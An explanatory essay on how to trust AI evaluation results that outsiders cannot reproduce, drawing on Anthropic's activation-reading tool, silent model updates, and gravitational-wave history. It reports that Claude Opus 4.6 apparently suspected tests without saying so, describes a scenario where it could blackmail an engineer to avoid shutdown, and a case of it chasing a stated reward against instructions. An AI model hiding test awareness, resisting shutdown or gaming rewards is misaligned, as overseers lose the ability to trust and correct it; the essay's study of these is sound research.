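# How to verify results from new AI evaluation tools that few outsiders can reproduce

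## What it takes to check a measurement that few people can repeat

In May 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that a new tool had found signs inside its model Claude Opus 4.6 that the model suspected some safety tests were tests, but didn't say so. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs 16 percent of the time in a test of whether the model deletes files or does other damage while programming, although the model never mentioned a suspicion in its text. Outsiders cannot rerun this measurement on Claude Opus 4.6, because the tool works on numbers inside the model and Anthropic does not release the model.

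AI evaluation measures what an AI system can do and how it tends to behave. Developers rely on these measurements when deciding whether to release a model, and governments, customers and other researchers often have to accept the published numbers without checking them. In the older sciences, people come to trust a surprising measurement when a second laboratory repeats it. Few or no outsiders can repeat some of the newest AI measurements, so the question is what other evidence could justify trusting them.

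The tool in the Anthropic case, a natural language autoencoder, reads a language model's activations. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token, which the next layer uses to compute its own list. The model uses the last layer's numbers to calculate a probability for each token that could come next. The intermediate lists are called activations. They contain what the model has worked out about the text so far, for instance that the user's first language is probably Russian, or that the line needs a rhyme for "grab it". The individual numbers have no labels, so a person needs a tool to interpret them. The activations exist only on the computers that run the model, and someone who uses the model over the internet receives only text.

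### The basic terms

An instrument is any tool or procedure that turns an AI system's behaviour or internal states into a reported result. It includes the scoring rule, so a set of programming problems is an instrument only when combined with the program that marks the answers. The target system is the model being tested, together with its settings and surrounding software. The same model with and without web search counts as two target systems.

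Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same party repeats the same measurement under the same conditions, as when one team runs a coding test twice in an afternoon and compares the scores. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when a different party makes the measurement with its own staff and set-up, such as a university group that runs the coding test on its own machines. Both definitions follow the international vocabulary of measurement from JCGM (2012), a joint committee of standards and scientific bodies. Repeatability covers only measurements made within a short period, a condition that matters a good deal for AI. A company that reruns its test after three months is checking what JCGM calls intermediate precision, because other things may have changed in the meantime.

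An instrument is reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what its makers say it measures. It can easily be reliable without being valid. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), the technical paper behind Anthropic's announcement, used a grading model to decide whether each of the tool's explanations referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97 percent. That is decent evidence that the grading is reliable, but it is not evidence that the explanations are valid, meaning that they match what went on inside Claude.

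Ground truth is the correct answer, established without the instrument under test, such as the solution to an arithmetic problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that nobody can look up the ground truth for a model's belief about its situation. Calibration means testing an instrument on inputs whose correct reading the tester knows or controls, to learn the instrument's errors. For example, a tester might train a model to pursue a hidden goal and then count how often the tool finds it. JCGM's full definition adds a step in which the tester uses the results from known cases to convert a raw reading into a result. Anthropic's researchers do not take this step. They caution that a reading of 20 percent does not mean that the model believes it is in a test 20 percent of the time, and they recommend using the readings only to compare one test or condition with another.

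### Three barriers to repetition

Closed weights are the most obvious barrier. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns input into output. Only the developer has a closed model's weights, but anyone can download an open-weight model and, with enough computing power, run it and look at every activation. Developers sometimes give selected outsiders more access than the public gets, though how much varies widely.

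Testers have a good reason to keep test items secret. Once questions and answers circulate, they can end up in the next model's training data, and a high score may then reflect memorization. Even testing a closed model can leak the questions if its developer trains on user data. But an outsider who cannot see the questions cannot rerun the test on another model or notice that a question is ambiguous or the answer key is wrong.

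Some people could repeat a measurement if they had the money or the skill. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the main stage of training their tool for Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model that is small by current standards, took a day and a half on 16 high-end H100 chips. They warn that the whole procedure may be prohibitively expensive for the largest models. The finished tool is also slow to use. It writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, which makes it impractical to cover more than roughly ten thousand tokens of a single transcript. When a test needs people to mark the answers and is hard enough, there are also too few people able to mark it.

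### What a closed model does to an inference

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, March 2026) sets out what an outside scientist can validly conclude from experiments on closed models. The first threat to validity it lists is a change of version. A result supports conclusions about a model only if the same name still leads to the same model next month, and providers sometimes change models without announcing it. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of change. In version drift, the model behind the name stays the same, but the provider changes its delivery, for example the safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model.

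Results from the same hosted model can change over time, by widely varying amounts. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked the errors of OpenAI's models on a materials-science task over 18 months and found variations of up to 9 percent for GPT-4 and 19 percent for GPT-3.5. One shift occurred within a single day in November 2024, after a change on the provider's side. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), a study of how AI agents adapt to the model that judges them, reports a far more drastic change. With GPT-4o as the judge, the influence under study averaged 1.176 across eight runs in May 2026, but was exactly zero in each of eight runs of the same protocol in June, under the same dated model name.

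The study calls a silent update the only plausible explanation. That seems too quick, since a fault in the surrounding software could also produce a row of exact zeros. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), for example, corrects an initial report that the models of two Chinese developers were structurally inaccessible, because a time limit in its own software could have caused the failures. For GPT-4o the doubt will probably remain, because nobody outside OpenAI can compare the model served in May with the one served in June.

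Open weights solve the problem for people who run the model themselves. The evidence suggests they don't solve it for people who rent the model from a hosting company, although Michaelov and colleagues believe they do. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) queried 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and tracked the probabilities returned for a single token, which shift when the model or the way it is served changes. It detected 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. Two hosting companies, asked to confirm earlier suspected changes, replied that they could not share details. The results show that a hosted open-weight model can change, but not that open-weight models change more often than closed ones, since many closed models return no probabilities and so can't be monitored this way. For regulators, this means the model described in a compliance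 document may not be the one that customers get, as *Silent Updates* (2026) points out.

Even when a closed product is stable, it is unclear which part of it produced the score. The product combines a language model with a hidden system prompt (standing instructions that the provider places before the user's text), filters, web search, and reasoning steps that the user never sees. If it does well at arithmetic, the score may reflect the model's own ability or a calculator attached to it, and an outsider cannot tell which. Michaelov and colleagues see no reliable remedy unless the provider offers the model without these additions.

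Text output also carries too little information for many tests. To find out whether a model understands grammar, researchers prefer to compare the probabilities it assigns to a correct sentence and an almost identical faulty one. They cannot do this with a product that returns only text. They can ask the model which sentence is correct, but that is a different task, and earlier research suggests that it favours larger and more heavily tuned models. Researchers have the same difficulty estimating a model's confidence from text alone, and they cannot study its activations at all.

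Even when a model's weights are open, unknown training data can make its test scores unreliable. If the training text included test questions, the score is inflated by an amount that no outsider can estimate. Most developers who publish weights do not publish the training data, but a few model families, such as Pythia and OLMo, come with both.

Some conclusions hold despite these threats. If a closed model has produced a correct mathematical proof even once, we know it can be done, whatever the provider later does to the model. Claims about how well a closed model performs, or how it compares with another, hold only in principle, and outsiders can't establish claims about its internal mechanisms at all. Michaelov and colleagues advise scientists to use open-weight models wherever they can. That is sensible for studying language models in general, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know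 about Claude Opus 4.6 in particular. Anthropic avoids most of these threats because it can establish which version it ran, what software surrounded it and what went into its training, but readers of its reports can't check these things themselves.

### Four checks that go by the name of replication

Researchers disagree about what "replicate" and "reproduce" mean. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) announced that ACM, a professional society for computing, was swapping its definitions of the two words. Since then, ACM has called a result reproduced when an independent group obtains it with the authors' own materials, and replicated when the group builds its own. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) instead distinguishes between analysing existing data again and repeating the experiment to get new data. It is safer to name each check by what the checker does.

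Recomputing a result from released records is the check that takes the least work. The checker repeats the analysis using the transcripts, grades and settings that the first team saved. With the records of the Anthropic study, an outsider could regrade the tool's explanations and recalculate the percentages. This can reveal arithmetic mistakes, bugs in the scoring program and grading rules that favor the preferred answer. It also works when the model is no longer available. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* tested eight model variants, four of which the provider withdrew a month after the measurements, so nobody can run the study again as specified. Several of its main analyses can still be recalculated from 293 saved raw records. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* states that half of the paper would be impossible to refute if only summary tables were available. Recomputing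 can't detect problems that arose before the records existed, such as leaked test questions or a tool that makes things up, and it can't reveal runs that the first team left out.

Rerunning the same instrument on the same system produces new data, so it can expose a result that was lucky or that depended on an unreported setting. In one experiment, Anthropic researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward and asked it for a random odd number. It almost always gave an even one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the effect depended on small details of the prompt and the sampling, and appeared not to replicate through the public interface, the only version most outsiders could try.

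A rerun won't reveal errors that are built into the instrument. JCGM defines systematic error as the part of measurement error that stays constant, or varies predictably, when someone repeats the measurement. For example, a thermometer that reads two degrees high does so for everyone. If a tool tends to produce made-up references to testing, the second team will get them too. If a rerun gives a different result, the checker still has to find out whether the first result was wrong or the system has changed since, which is the difficulty with GPT-4o.

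Anyone with an open-weight model, enough computing power and a usable description can try rebuilding the tool on another system. Anthropic released the training code for its tool, along with finished versions for several open models. The same approach works for other ways of reading activations, such as the Jacobian lens, which renders an activation as the words it would make the model more likely to say. A rebuild can expose a method that depends on unpublished tricks or works only on the model it was designed for. Outsiders can also measure how often their copy is wrong. But a rebuild cannot confirm the original reading, because a result showing that an open model recognises when it is being tested applies only to that model. A failed rebuild is also hard to interpret, because the method may be unsound, the copy may be poor, or the smaller model may lack whatever the tool picked up in the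 larger one.

The remaining option is to test the same claim with a different instrument, a form of what *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* calls conceptual replication. This is the check that can catch a systematic error. Anthropic's study contains a small example, in a simulated scenario where Claude can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found suspicion of a test more often by reading what Claude wrote than by using the new tool, so the tool was evidently undercounting. They attribute this to sampling only 50 tokens from responses several thousand tokens long. That can explain only part of the undercount, because they also found that the tool's explanations showed no suspicion even for tokens right beside the passage where Claude voiced it.

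When two instruments disagree, it is not always this clear which one is wrong. A tester could, for instance, ask the model afterwards whether the conversation came from a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that the model might then connect clues it had not connected at the time, or might not answer honestly, so a mismatch with their tool could come from an error in either method. Agreement can also mislead if the two instruments share a component. Two tools that send their output to the same grading model will share its mistakes, so the second result adds less evidence than it seems to.

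## Two measurements in physics that others could not repeat

In the early 1970s, one laboratory reported gravitational waves while several others with similar detectors found none, and physicists had to decide which instruments to trust. Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space that spread out from accelerating masses. Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts them, but nobody had observed one when Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland began looking for them. According to *Bars and Measures* (2000), a chapter of Marcia Bartusiak's history of the field, other physicists expected the search to take a century, and Weber thought his chance of success was very small.

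### Weber's detectors

Weber's detector was an aluminium cylinder, or bar, weighing about a ton and a half. A passing wave would stretch and squeeze the bar slightly and leave it ringing at 1,661 vibrations a second. But heat constantly makes the bar vibrate, and so does any disturbance in the building, so a single jump in the signal proves little.

Weber therefore ran two bars, one in Maryland and one at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, and counted the moments when both signals rose above a threshold. He estimated how many of these coincidences were due to chance by shifting one record in time against the other, which destroys any real match, and counting again. If the unshifted records gave clearly more coincidences than the shifted ones, something had probably reached both bars at once.

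Weber announced such an excess in 1969. TIME's *Far-Out Waves* reported soon afterwards that he had counted 200 bursts in six months and had won over many doubters. But the historian and philosopher of physics Allan Franklin puts Weber's rate at about a thousand times what general relativity led physicists to expect (Franklin (2010), in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*). Two physicists at IBM, Levine and Garwin (1975), pointed out in *Electronics for the IBM Gravity Wave Detector* that if the pulses came from our galaxy, each would require a large fraction of a sun's mass to turn into gravitational waves. At a few pulses a day, much of the galaxy would disappear within 100 million years, yet other evidence puts its age at around 10 billion years.

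### What the rival groups found

James Levine and Richard Garwin built their own bar to find out whether pulses of the size and number that Weber claimed existed. Every 24 milliseconds, their system measured how much the bar's vibration had changed. Heat and amplifier noise produce many small changes and very few large ones, in a pattern that physicists can calculate:

N(E) = N₀ exp(−E/kTₑ)

Here N(E) is the number of changes with energy E, and N₀ sets the overall scale. Boltzmann's constant, k, converts temperature into energy. Tₑ is the effective temperature of the noise, which is 18.5 degrees above absolute zero for this bar. Gravitational pulses would produce more large changes than noise alone would. In 27 days of data from December 1973, Levine and Garwin obtained about 41 million values and found only one substantially above the noise.

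A null result is weak evidence if the detector could not have registered a pulse. The IBM team therefore placed a metal plate near one end of the bar and applied a voltage, so that the electric force pushed the bar with a known energy. They introduced 100 pulses at random times, each with three times the bar's average thermal energy, and their normal search program, run blind, found 98. *Absence of gravity wave signals in a bar at 1695 Hz* (1973) describes an earlier version with a 118-kilogram bar, which detected only 60 percent of somewhat weaker test pulses. These detection rates apply only to pulses of the strength tested.

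Franklin counts six experiments that failed to find Weber's pulses. The groups exchanged data and analysis programs to check one another's results. They also considered whether their method of analysis had made them miss the pulses. Weber used a nonlinear method, based on the square of the signal, and his critics preferred a linear one. When they applied his method to their own data, they still found no pulses.

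Meanwhile, other physicists had found faults in Weber's own results. *Detection of gravity waves challenged*, published in Physics Today in December 1974, contained a letter from Garwin describing these faults, followed by Weber's reply. David Douglass of the University of Rochester had found that Weber's program mishandled the edges of each stretch of data. If one bar registered an event in the first or last tenth of a second, the program matched it with the next event from the other bar, whenever that came. On a four-day tape that Douglass examined, this error had created nearly all of the supposedly real coincidences.

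Weber had also told other physicists about an excess of coincidences between a Maryland bar and Douglass's bar in Rochester. His group had assumed that both records used the same time zone, but one used Eastern Daylight Time and the other Greenwich Mean Time, so the events they matched were four hours apart.

Garwin also suspected that the Maryland group chose its thresholds in a way that favoured a positive result. To show how much this could matter, Levine generated two streams of random numbers and divided them into 40 segments. For each segment, he tried three thresholds per stream and kept the combination that gave the most coincidences. This produced 258 more coincidences than the 1,811 expected by chance, an excess six times a typical chance fluctuation. The simulation proved that choosing thresholds this way could produce a false signal, but not that Weber's group had done so.

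Weber conceded the programming error but disputed the conclusion. In his reply in Physics Today, he wrote that the corrected tape still gave about eight events a day, and that two other laboratories had made larger errors when they processed it. He also criticized the IBM experiment, pointing out that its bar had a tenth of the mass of his smallest working detector and was among the least sensitive of nine in operation. He wrote that a collaboration between Munich and Frascati, whose bars were as heavy as his, had also seen a significant number of coincidences. Kafka and Schnupp of that collaboration later published a final negative result from an experiment they had made as similar to Weber's as possible.

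By 1975, most physicists had rejected Weber's claim, but he defended it until his death in 2000. In 1976 he published data showing an excess at several different thresholds. This bore directly on the charge of selection, but nobody tried to answer it. Franklin suggests that the only way to check this defence may have been to let another physicist reanalyse Weber's data. Douglass had already found the programming error only because he had a copy of one of Weber's tapes.

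### The experimenter's regress

The sociologist Harry Collins, who began studying gravitational-wave researchers in 1972, doubts that failed replications could have settled the dispute by themselves. He calls the difficulty the experimenter's regress. As restated by Collins (2018), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, the argument has four steps:

1. A difficult experiment depends on skills that nobody has fully written down. A team can follow the published description and still end up with a bad detector.
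2. The only reliable sign of a good detector is that it gives the right result.
3. When scientists disagree about whether something exists, they do not know what the right result is.
4. If a second team finds nothing, either there is nothing to find or its detector is bad, and the experiment alone cannot tell them which.

Weber took IBM's null result as a sign of a poor detector, while Garwin thought it showed that the pulses did not exist.

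The regress doesn't arise when everyone agrees what success looks like. Collins had also studied a physicist called Harrison, who struggled to build copies of a type of gas laser even though he had experience and good contacts with experts. Harrison could always tell whether a copy worked, because a working laser of this type could vaporize concrete.

In *Paper 2*, a summary of a 1981 article, Collins attributes the end of the argument over Weber's waves largely to how physicists presented their results. Replication could not end it, because each null result could have meant either that there were no waves or that the experimenters lacked skill. Garwin was the first to publish an unambiguous verdict, and others followed. Collins does not conclude that Weber's critics were irrational or that replication is impossible.

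### Whether calibration breaks the circle

Franklin thinks the evidence was sufficient, mainly because Weber's critics calibrated their detectors with pulses of known energy and could detect them. Physicists knew when they had pushed the detector's bar and how hard, so they could test whether it worked without first agreeing about gravitational waves. This challenges the premise that physicists can identify a good detector only by whether it gives the right result. Franklin reports that neither Weber nor his critics could detect such pulses when they used Weber's method of analysis.

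The errors in Weber's analysis are a separate argument that doesn't challenge any of the four steps of the regress. The regress concerns what to conclude when a second team finds nothing. Anyone who had the tape could see that a bug had created most of its coincidences, however good or bad the IBM detector was. This seems to me the more secure part of Franklin's case. It is also narrower, because the bug explained only particular coincidences and Weber claimed that others remained.

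In *Paper 3*, a summary of a chapter of his 1985 book, Collins answers the argument from calibration. An electrostatic pulse is a substitute for a gravitational wave, and physicists can disagree about whether it acts on the bar in the same way. Weber could have resisted longer by refusing to accept the pulse as a substitute. Some groups calibrated with gravity, for instance by spinning a dumbbell near the bar, but Weber could have rejected that too, because the pull of a nearby mass is not a wave. Collins thus restores the disputed premise in a narrower form: good results with a substitute identify a good detector only if the substitute resembles a gravitational wave.

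Weber did make a similar argument. He admitted that the linear method was better at detecting short pulses, the kind most physicists expected, and concluded that real gravitational waves must produce longer ones. Ronald Drever, who led a group in Glasgow, had already looked for longer pulses and found none. Weber had also speculated that a wave might release energy stored in the bar, which would make his detector far more sensitive than anyone had calculated. Drever's group tested this by injecting pulses too weak to register, to see whether the bar would amplify them. In two months, none became detectable.

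Collins is right that a determined defender can always reject the calibration signal, but the defender must then say how the real signal differs, and other people can often test that. Calibration therefore replaces a general argument about who is competent with narrower questions about that signal. Franklin concedes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that the gravitational-wave case is atypical, because in most experiments nobody seriously doubts the calibration signal.

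The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, poses a different problem for Franklin. His argument works best when physicists calibrate first, with a signal unrelated to the one they are looking for. At the collider, they do part of the calibration with the same kinds of collisions they are studying, so Franklin cannot treat calibration and measurement as fully independent. To measure the mass of the top quark, for example, they use the mass of the W boson, a particle that appears when the top quark decays. This is not circular, because they take the W boson's mass from the combined results of many experiments, and it does not depend on the answer they hope to get for the top quark. Since physicists can check many parts of the apparatus against values they already know, Collins's premise that only the right result can identify a good detector is too crude for this case.

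Those values come from earlier measurements, which also needed calibration. Boyd, in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics*, accepts that this chain has no absolutely certain starting point. Physicists end the chain by provisionally adopting some assumptions, which they revise if later results conflict. Calibration can therefore give good reasons to trust an instrument, but not proof.

*Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* (2022) looks for common ground between Collins and Franklin. It argues that the experiments alone may not have settled the dispute, but that physicists had good reasons to find some experimenters more credible than others. On this view, an experimenter's credibility can be evidence about their result. Collins's study of another disputed measurement shows how researchers judge credibility.

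### Sapphire and tacit knowledge

For about twenty years, a team led by Vladimir Braginsky at Moscow State University reported extremely high quality factors for sapphire, up to 400 million at room temperature. The quality factor, or Q, describes how slowly a vibrating object loses energy, and is defined as 2π times the stored energy divided by the energy lost in one cycle. The team's small crystals vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so at a Q of 400 million the vibration would take close to an hour to fall to about a third of its initial size. Gravitational-wave researchers wanted to know whether the figure was right because a high Q would make sapphire a good material for the mirrors of their next detectors.

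Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Glasgow and Perth tried to repeat the measurement. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) reports that nobody outside Moscow measured a Q above about 50 million until the summer of 1999. Some Western scientists doubted the Russian figures. Others wondered whether the Russians had special crystals, perhaps developed for military use, and the Moscow team did nothing to clear this up.

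There was some reason to believe the higher number, because mistakes in measuring Q usually make it look too low. To measure Q, an experimenter hangs a crystal from a thread in a vacuum chamber, sets it vibrating and records how fast the vibration dies away. Energy can leak out through the thread, the clamp or the remaining air, but it is hard to add energy by accident. In Weber's measurement, by contrast, an error in the analysis could easily create false coincidences.

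In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. They did not achieve a high Q on either visit. Checkhov left behind a piece of sapphire he believed was good. Over three weeks, the Glasgow group tried 20 ways of suspending it and never got a Q above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had said.

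They continued to trust him. The group's leader told Collins that he had watched Checkhov adjust the apparatus and correctly predict which changes would help and which would make things worse. In June 1999, Checkhov returned with another crystal, and after a week's work the group measured a Q above 100 million. They then got a similar value with American-grown sapphire. A member of the group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with an American crystal and no Russians present, so special Russian crystals and Checkhov's handling of the apparatus could not explain the result.

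Collins uses the term tacit knowledge for what scientists can pass on through personal contact but have not or cannot put into words, formulas or diagrams. Much of what the Glasgow group learned was mundane. They had suspended the crystal with steel piano wire, while Checkhov used fine silk thread. He also kept the thread very short, which made it less likely to vibrate at the crystal's frequency and drain its energy. Before each run, the group had pumped air out of the chamber for two and a half hours. Checkhov halved that time by accepting a poorer vacuum for trial runs and saving the best vacuum for the final measurement.

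Grease on the thread was critical. The Moscow team mentioned in their book that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important, but they could not convey in writing how much to use. Checkhov sometimes greased the silk by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. When the Glasgow physicists copied him, they found that only some people had suitable skin, and began recording in the lab notebook whose grease they had used.

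They also learned how long to keep measuring. They had been inclined to accept a Q if several runs in one morning gave the same value. Checkhov would continue for days, making tiny changes to the set-up, before he believed such a result.

Collins gives several reasons why papers left these things out. Some details would take up too much space, and researchers prefer to keep others secret. Sometimes the author doesn't realize that the reader needs to know something, and the reader doesn't know to ask. Other things, such as the right amount of grease, have to be shown. Experimenters may also do something important without noticing it. Longer papers would help with some of these problems but not with the last.

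Collins suggests that papers report how hard a measurement was. They could give the number of months and failed attempts before the first success, and the number of attempts still needed for each new sample. Someone trying to repeat the work could then tell whether ten failures were suspicious or normal.

The sapphire case also shows that trust can come before replication. The Glasgow group eventually succeeded after months of failure, but might have given up if they hadn't believed the Russians. This is a reason to arrange laboratory visits. But trust is hardly a substitute for a measurement, because it would also have kept the group trying for longer if the original claim had been false.

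### The blind injection of 2010

By 2010, physicists were looking for gravitational waves with much more sensitive instruments. LIGO, with observatories in Washington State and Louisiana, and Virgo, near Pisa, used lasers to measure tiny changes in the distance between suspended masses. Nobody had yet made an accepted detection. The two collaborations decided to test themselves with a blind injection, a fake signal that a few members would add without telling the others.

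About five people knew whether and when a fake signal would be injected, according to Nautilus' *The Astrophysicists Who Faked It*, an account by two participants, Jonah Kanner and Alan Weinstein. Many senior managers did not know. The injectors created the signal by using a magnetic field to nudge one of the suspended masses, as a passing wave might. This left traces in certain data channels, which the other scientists promised not to look at. They knew there might be several fake signals or none.

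On 16 September 2010, the detectors picked up a strong signal that looked like two massive objects spiralling into each other. Nine scientists discussed it for half an hour and then pointed robotic telescopes at its apparent source. Over the next six months, the collaborations investigated the signal as if it were real. They searched for instrument faults, estimated the masses of the two objects and calculated that noise would produce such a coincidence only about once in 7,000 years. They also wrote a discovery paper and argued at length about whether its title should claim a detection or only evidence for one.

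An independent committee within the collaborations reviewed the work, and the members voted unanimously that it was good enough to announce. On 14 March 2011, the director of the LIGO Laboratory opened an envelope and revealed that the signal was fake.

The drill tested not only the search software but also how hundreds of people would weigh ambiguous evidence when a Nobel Prize might be at stake. Kanner and Weinstein describe the temptation to explain away a signal that seems too good to be true, and the opposite temptation to promote one because a discovery would be exciting. Because the signal might be an injection, sceptics had a reason to take it seriously and enthusiasts had a reason to doubt it. Nautilus reports that before the drill, it was unclear whether the collaboration would ever agree that it had enough evidence. Richard O'Shaughnessy, who helped lead the review of the source's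 estimated properties, describes the exercise in *Big Dig* as the first realistic test of the software used to estimate them.

The envelope also showed that the injectors had meant to simulate a neutron star merging with a black hole. The analysts had concluded that the signal looked like two black holes, and they had placed it in the wrong part of the sky. Within hours, the collaborations traced both discrepancies to the injection software. According to LIGO's account, the injectors had used an outdated model of the signal and had reversed a sign at one detector. Once the analysts allowed for these errors, they recovered the correct values. People who test an instrument against a supposedly known answer therefore need to check that answer as carefully as the instrument.

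A single injection could not show how often the collaborations would miss a real signal or approve a false one. Levine and Garwin had used 100 pulses to estimate how often their system would detect a pulse of one particular strength. Repeating the 2010 drill 100 times would have been impossible because each drill could occupy hundreds of people for months. The injected signal also resembled what the analysts expected, so it could not show how they would handle an unfamiliar one.

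The drill also could not rule out Collins's objection about stand-ins. The magnetic field moved the mass the way theory predicted a wave would, so the experiment could not confirm the theory. Collins, who followed the exercise closely, adds in his 2018 article that even in this case the scientists could not settle the matter from the data alone. They had to agree among themselves to rely on assumptions that no calculation could prove.

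On 14 September 2015, after LIGO had installed more sensitive detectors, another strong signal arrived. This time no injection team was active, and the scientists could look at the channel that would have recorded a fake signal. They found nothing there, and checked dozens of other channels in case a disgruntled colleague had planted a fake. They also reused the checklist from 2010. Some wanted to wait for a second event before claiming a detection, and a probable one arrived less than a month later. The collaborations announced the discovery in February 2016. As Collins observes, physicists can now judge a gravitational-wave experiment partly by its results, which they could not do during the dispute over Weber's bars.

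## Testing an instrument on cases where the answer is known

Levine and Garwin could give weight to their null result because they had pushed their bar with a known energy and seen the detector respond. Anthropic's researchers ran a similar check on natural language autoencoders (NLAs), the tool behind the report that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes suspects it is being tested without saying so. They ran the tool on inputs where they knew part of the correct reading, and they checked some of its other readings by different methods. The tool identified the theme of a text fairly well but was poor at details. It is harder to establish how well the tool identifies a model's beliefs, because nobody can look up the right answer.

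### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation from a fixed layer and writes a few short paragraphs about it, called an explanation. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to that point, predicts the original activation from the explanation alone, so any information it uses about that activation has to come through the text.

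Training reduces the reconstruction loss, which is the average squared distance between the original activation and the reconstructed one:

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, z is the explanation that the verbalizer writes for it, and AR(z) is the list of numbers that the reconstructor computes from z. E stands for the average over many activations and explanations. Because the size of L means little by itself, researchers convert it into the fraction of variance explained:

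FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignores the explanation and always returns h̄ has an FVE of 0, and a perfect one has an FVE of 1.

Plain copies of the model cannot serve as the verbalizer or the reconstructor. A language model has never been given an activation in place of a word, so its first attempts at an explanation are nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give both a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to guess what a language model would be thinking about there. They then train the verbalizer to write these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to recover the activations from the guesses. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

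In the main stage, the verbalizer writes its own explanations, and training makes it more likely to write ones that lead to accurate reconstructions. The reconstructor keeps learning from the new explanations. A penalty for drifting too far from the verbalizer's earlier writing style helps keep the text readable. The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

### Why a false explanation can reconstruct well

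Neither formula compares the explanation with the truth. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. They imagine an explanation that makes two claims, first that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and second that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim alone may be enough to reconstruct the activation. Replacing the second with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words happened to shift the reconstruction.

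An experiment on a small open model shows that an NLA can reconstruct almost as well as a normally trained one while making far fewer true claims. In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) used Anthropic's released code to train NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B. For one of them, they asked Claude to fill the warm start with statements that were related to the text but false. For example, given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. This NLA ended with an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normally trained one. A grading model judged 0.7 percent of its claims to be true of the text, compared with 7.6 percent for the normal one.

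These nearly worthless explanations reconstruct well partly because each one ends with a paragraph about the last token, which Claude usually quoted correctly even when told to make everything false. An NLA trained only on such final paragraphs reached an FVE of 0.67. Zhang and Turner also suggest that the false statements may vary with the text in a regular way, which the reconstructor could learn to decode.

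Training does remove some kinds of nonsense. In another run, every warm-start explanation ended with the statement that Carthage must be destroyed, and the verbalizer dropped it within 100 training steps. A statement that never changes takes up space without helping the reconstructor. But a false statement can survive training if it varies with the text in a way that helps the reconstructor.

These results come from a small model and a reduced training set, and Anthropic's own tool does much better. According to figures cited by Zhang and Turner, 64 percent of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes are true, compared with 28 percent of its claims about named entities and 24 percent of its claims about details. But its FVE was 0.61, lower than that of either Qwen tool, so FVE is a poor guide to which of two NLAs writes more truthful explanations.

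Reconstruction accuracy is also a poor guide to which of two similar explanations is true. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B by comparing how closely its reconstructor could recover an activation from each of two explanations. The activation's own explanation gave a closer reconstruction than one from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a copy with one claim changed, for instance from trademark law to copyright law, the original gave the closer reconstruction only 60.2 percent of the time. The 95 percent interval, 47 to 73 percent, includes the 50 percent expected from guessing.

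The second result is hard to interpret because Denamganaï assumes that the original explanation is true. If many of the explanation's claims were already false, as Zhang and Turner's figures for the same base model suggest, changing one would often replace one falsehood with another. In those cases the judge would have no reason to prefer the original, so 60.2 percent would understate its ability to recognise the truth. Either way, a good reconstruction doesn't show that a particular sentence in the explanation is true.

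### Tasks with known answers

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the explanations directly on five tasks where they knew what the activation ought to contain. In one, a conversation implies the user's occupation, and the explanation should mention it. In another, the model reads about 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square always marks the correct option or always marks a wrong one. A grader then tries to tell from the explanation which pattern was in the questions.

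Scores on the five tasks improved during training for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but some gains were small. On a classification task, the Opus 4.6 tool's score rose only from 83 to 86 percent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the activation may not contain the information the tool misses, that the test may be noisy, or that some information is hard to put into words. The high starting score also suggests that most of the tool's ability on this task came from the warm start rather than from learning to reconstruct.

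The researchers acknowledge a more serious weakness in all five tasks, which is that a language model given only the original text would probably do well on them too. The tasks therefore show that explanations contain correct information about the text, but not that they reveal anything a reader of the text would miss. Anurin, whose work Denamganaï summarises, found that the released NLAs for open models largely summarise their input.

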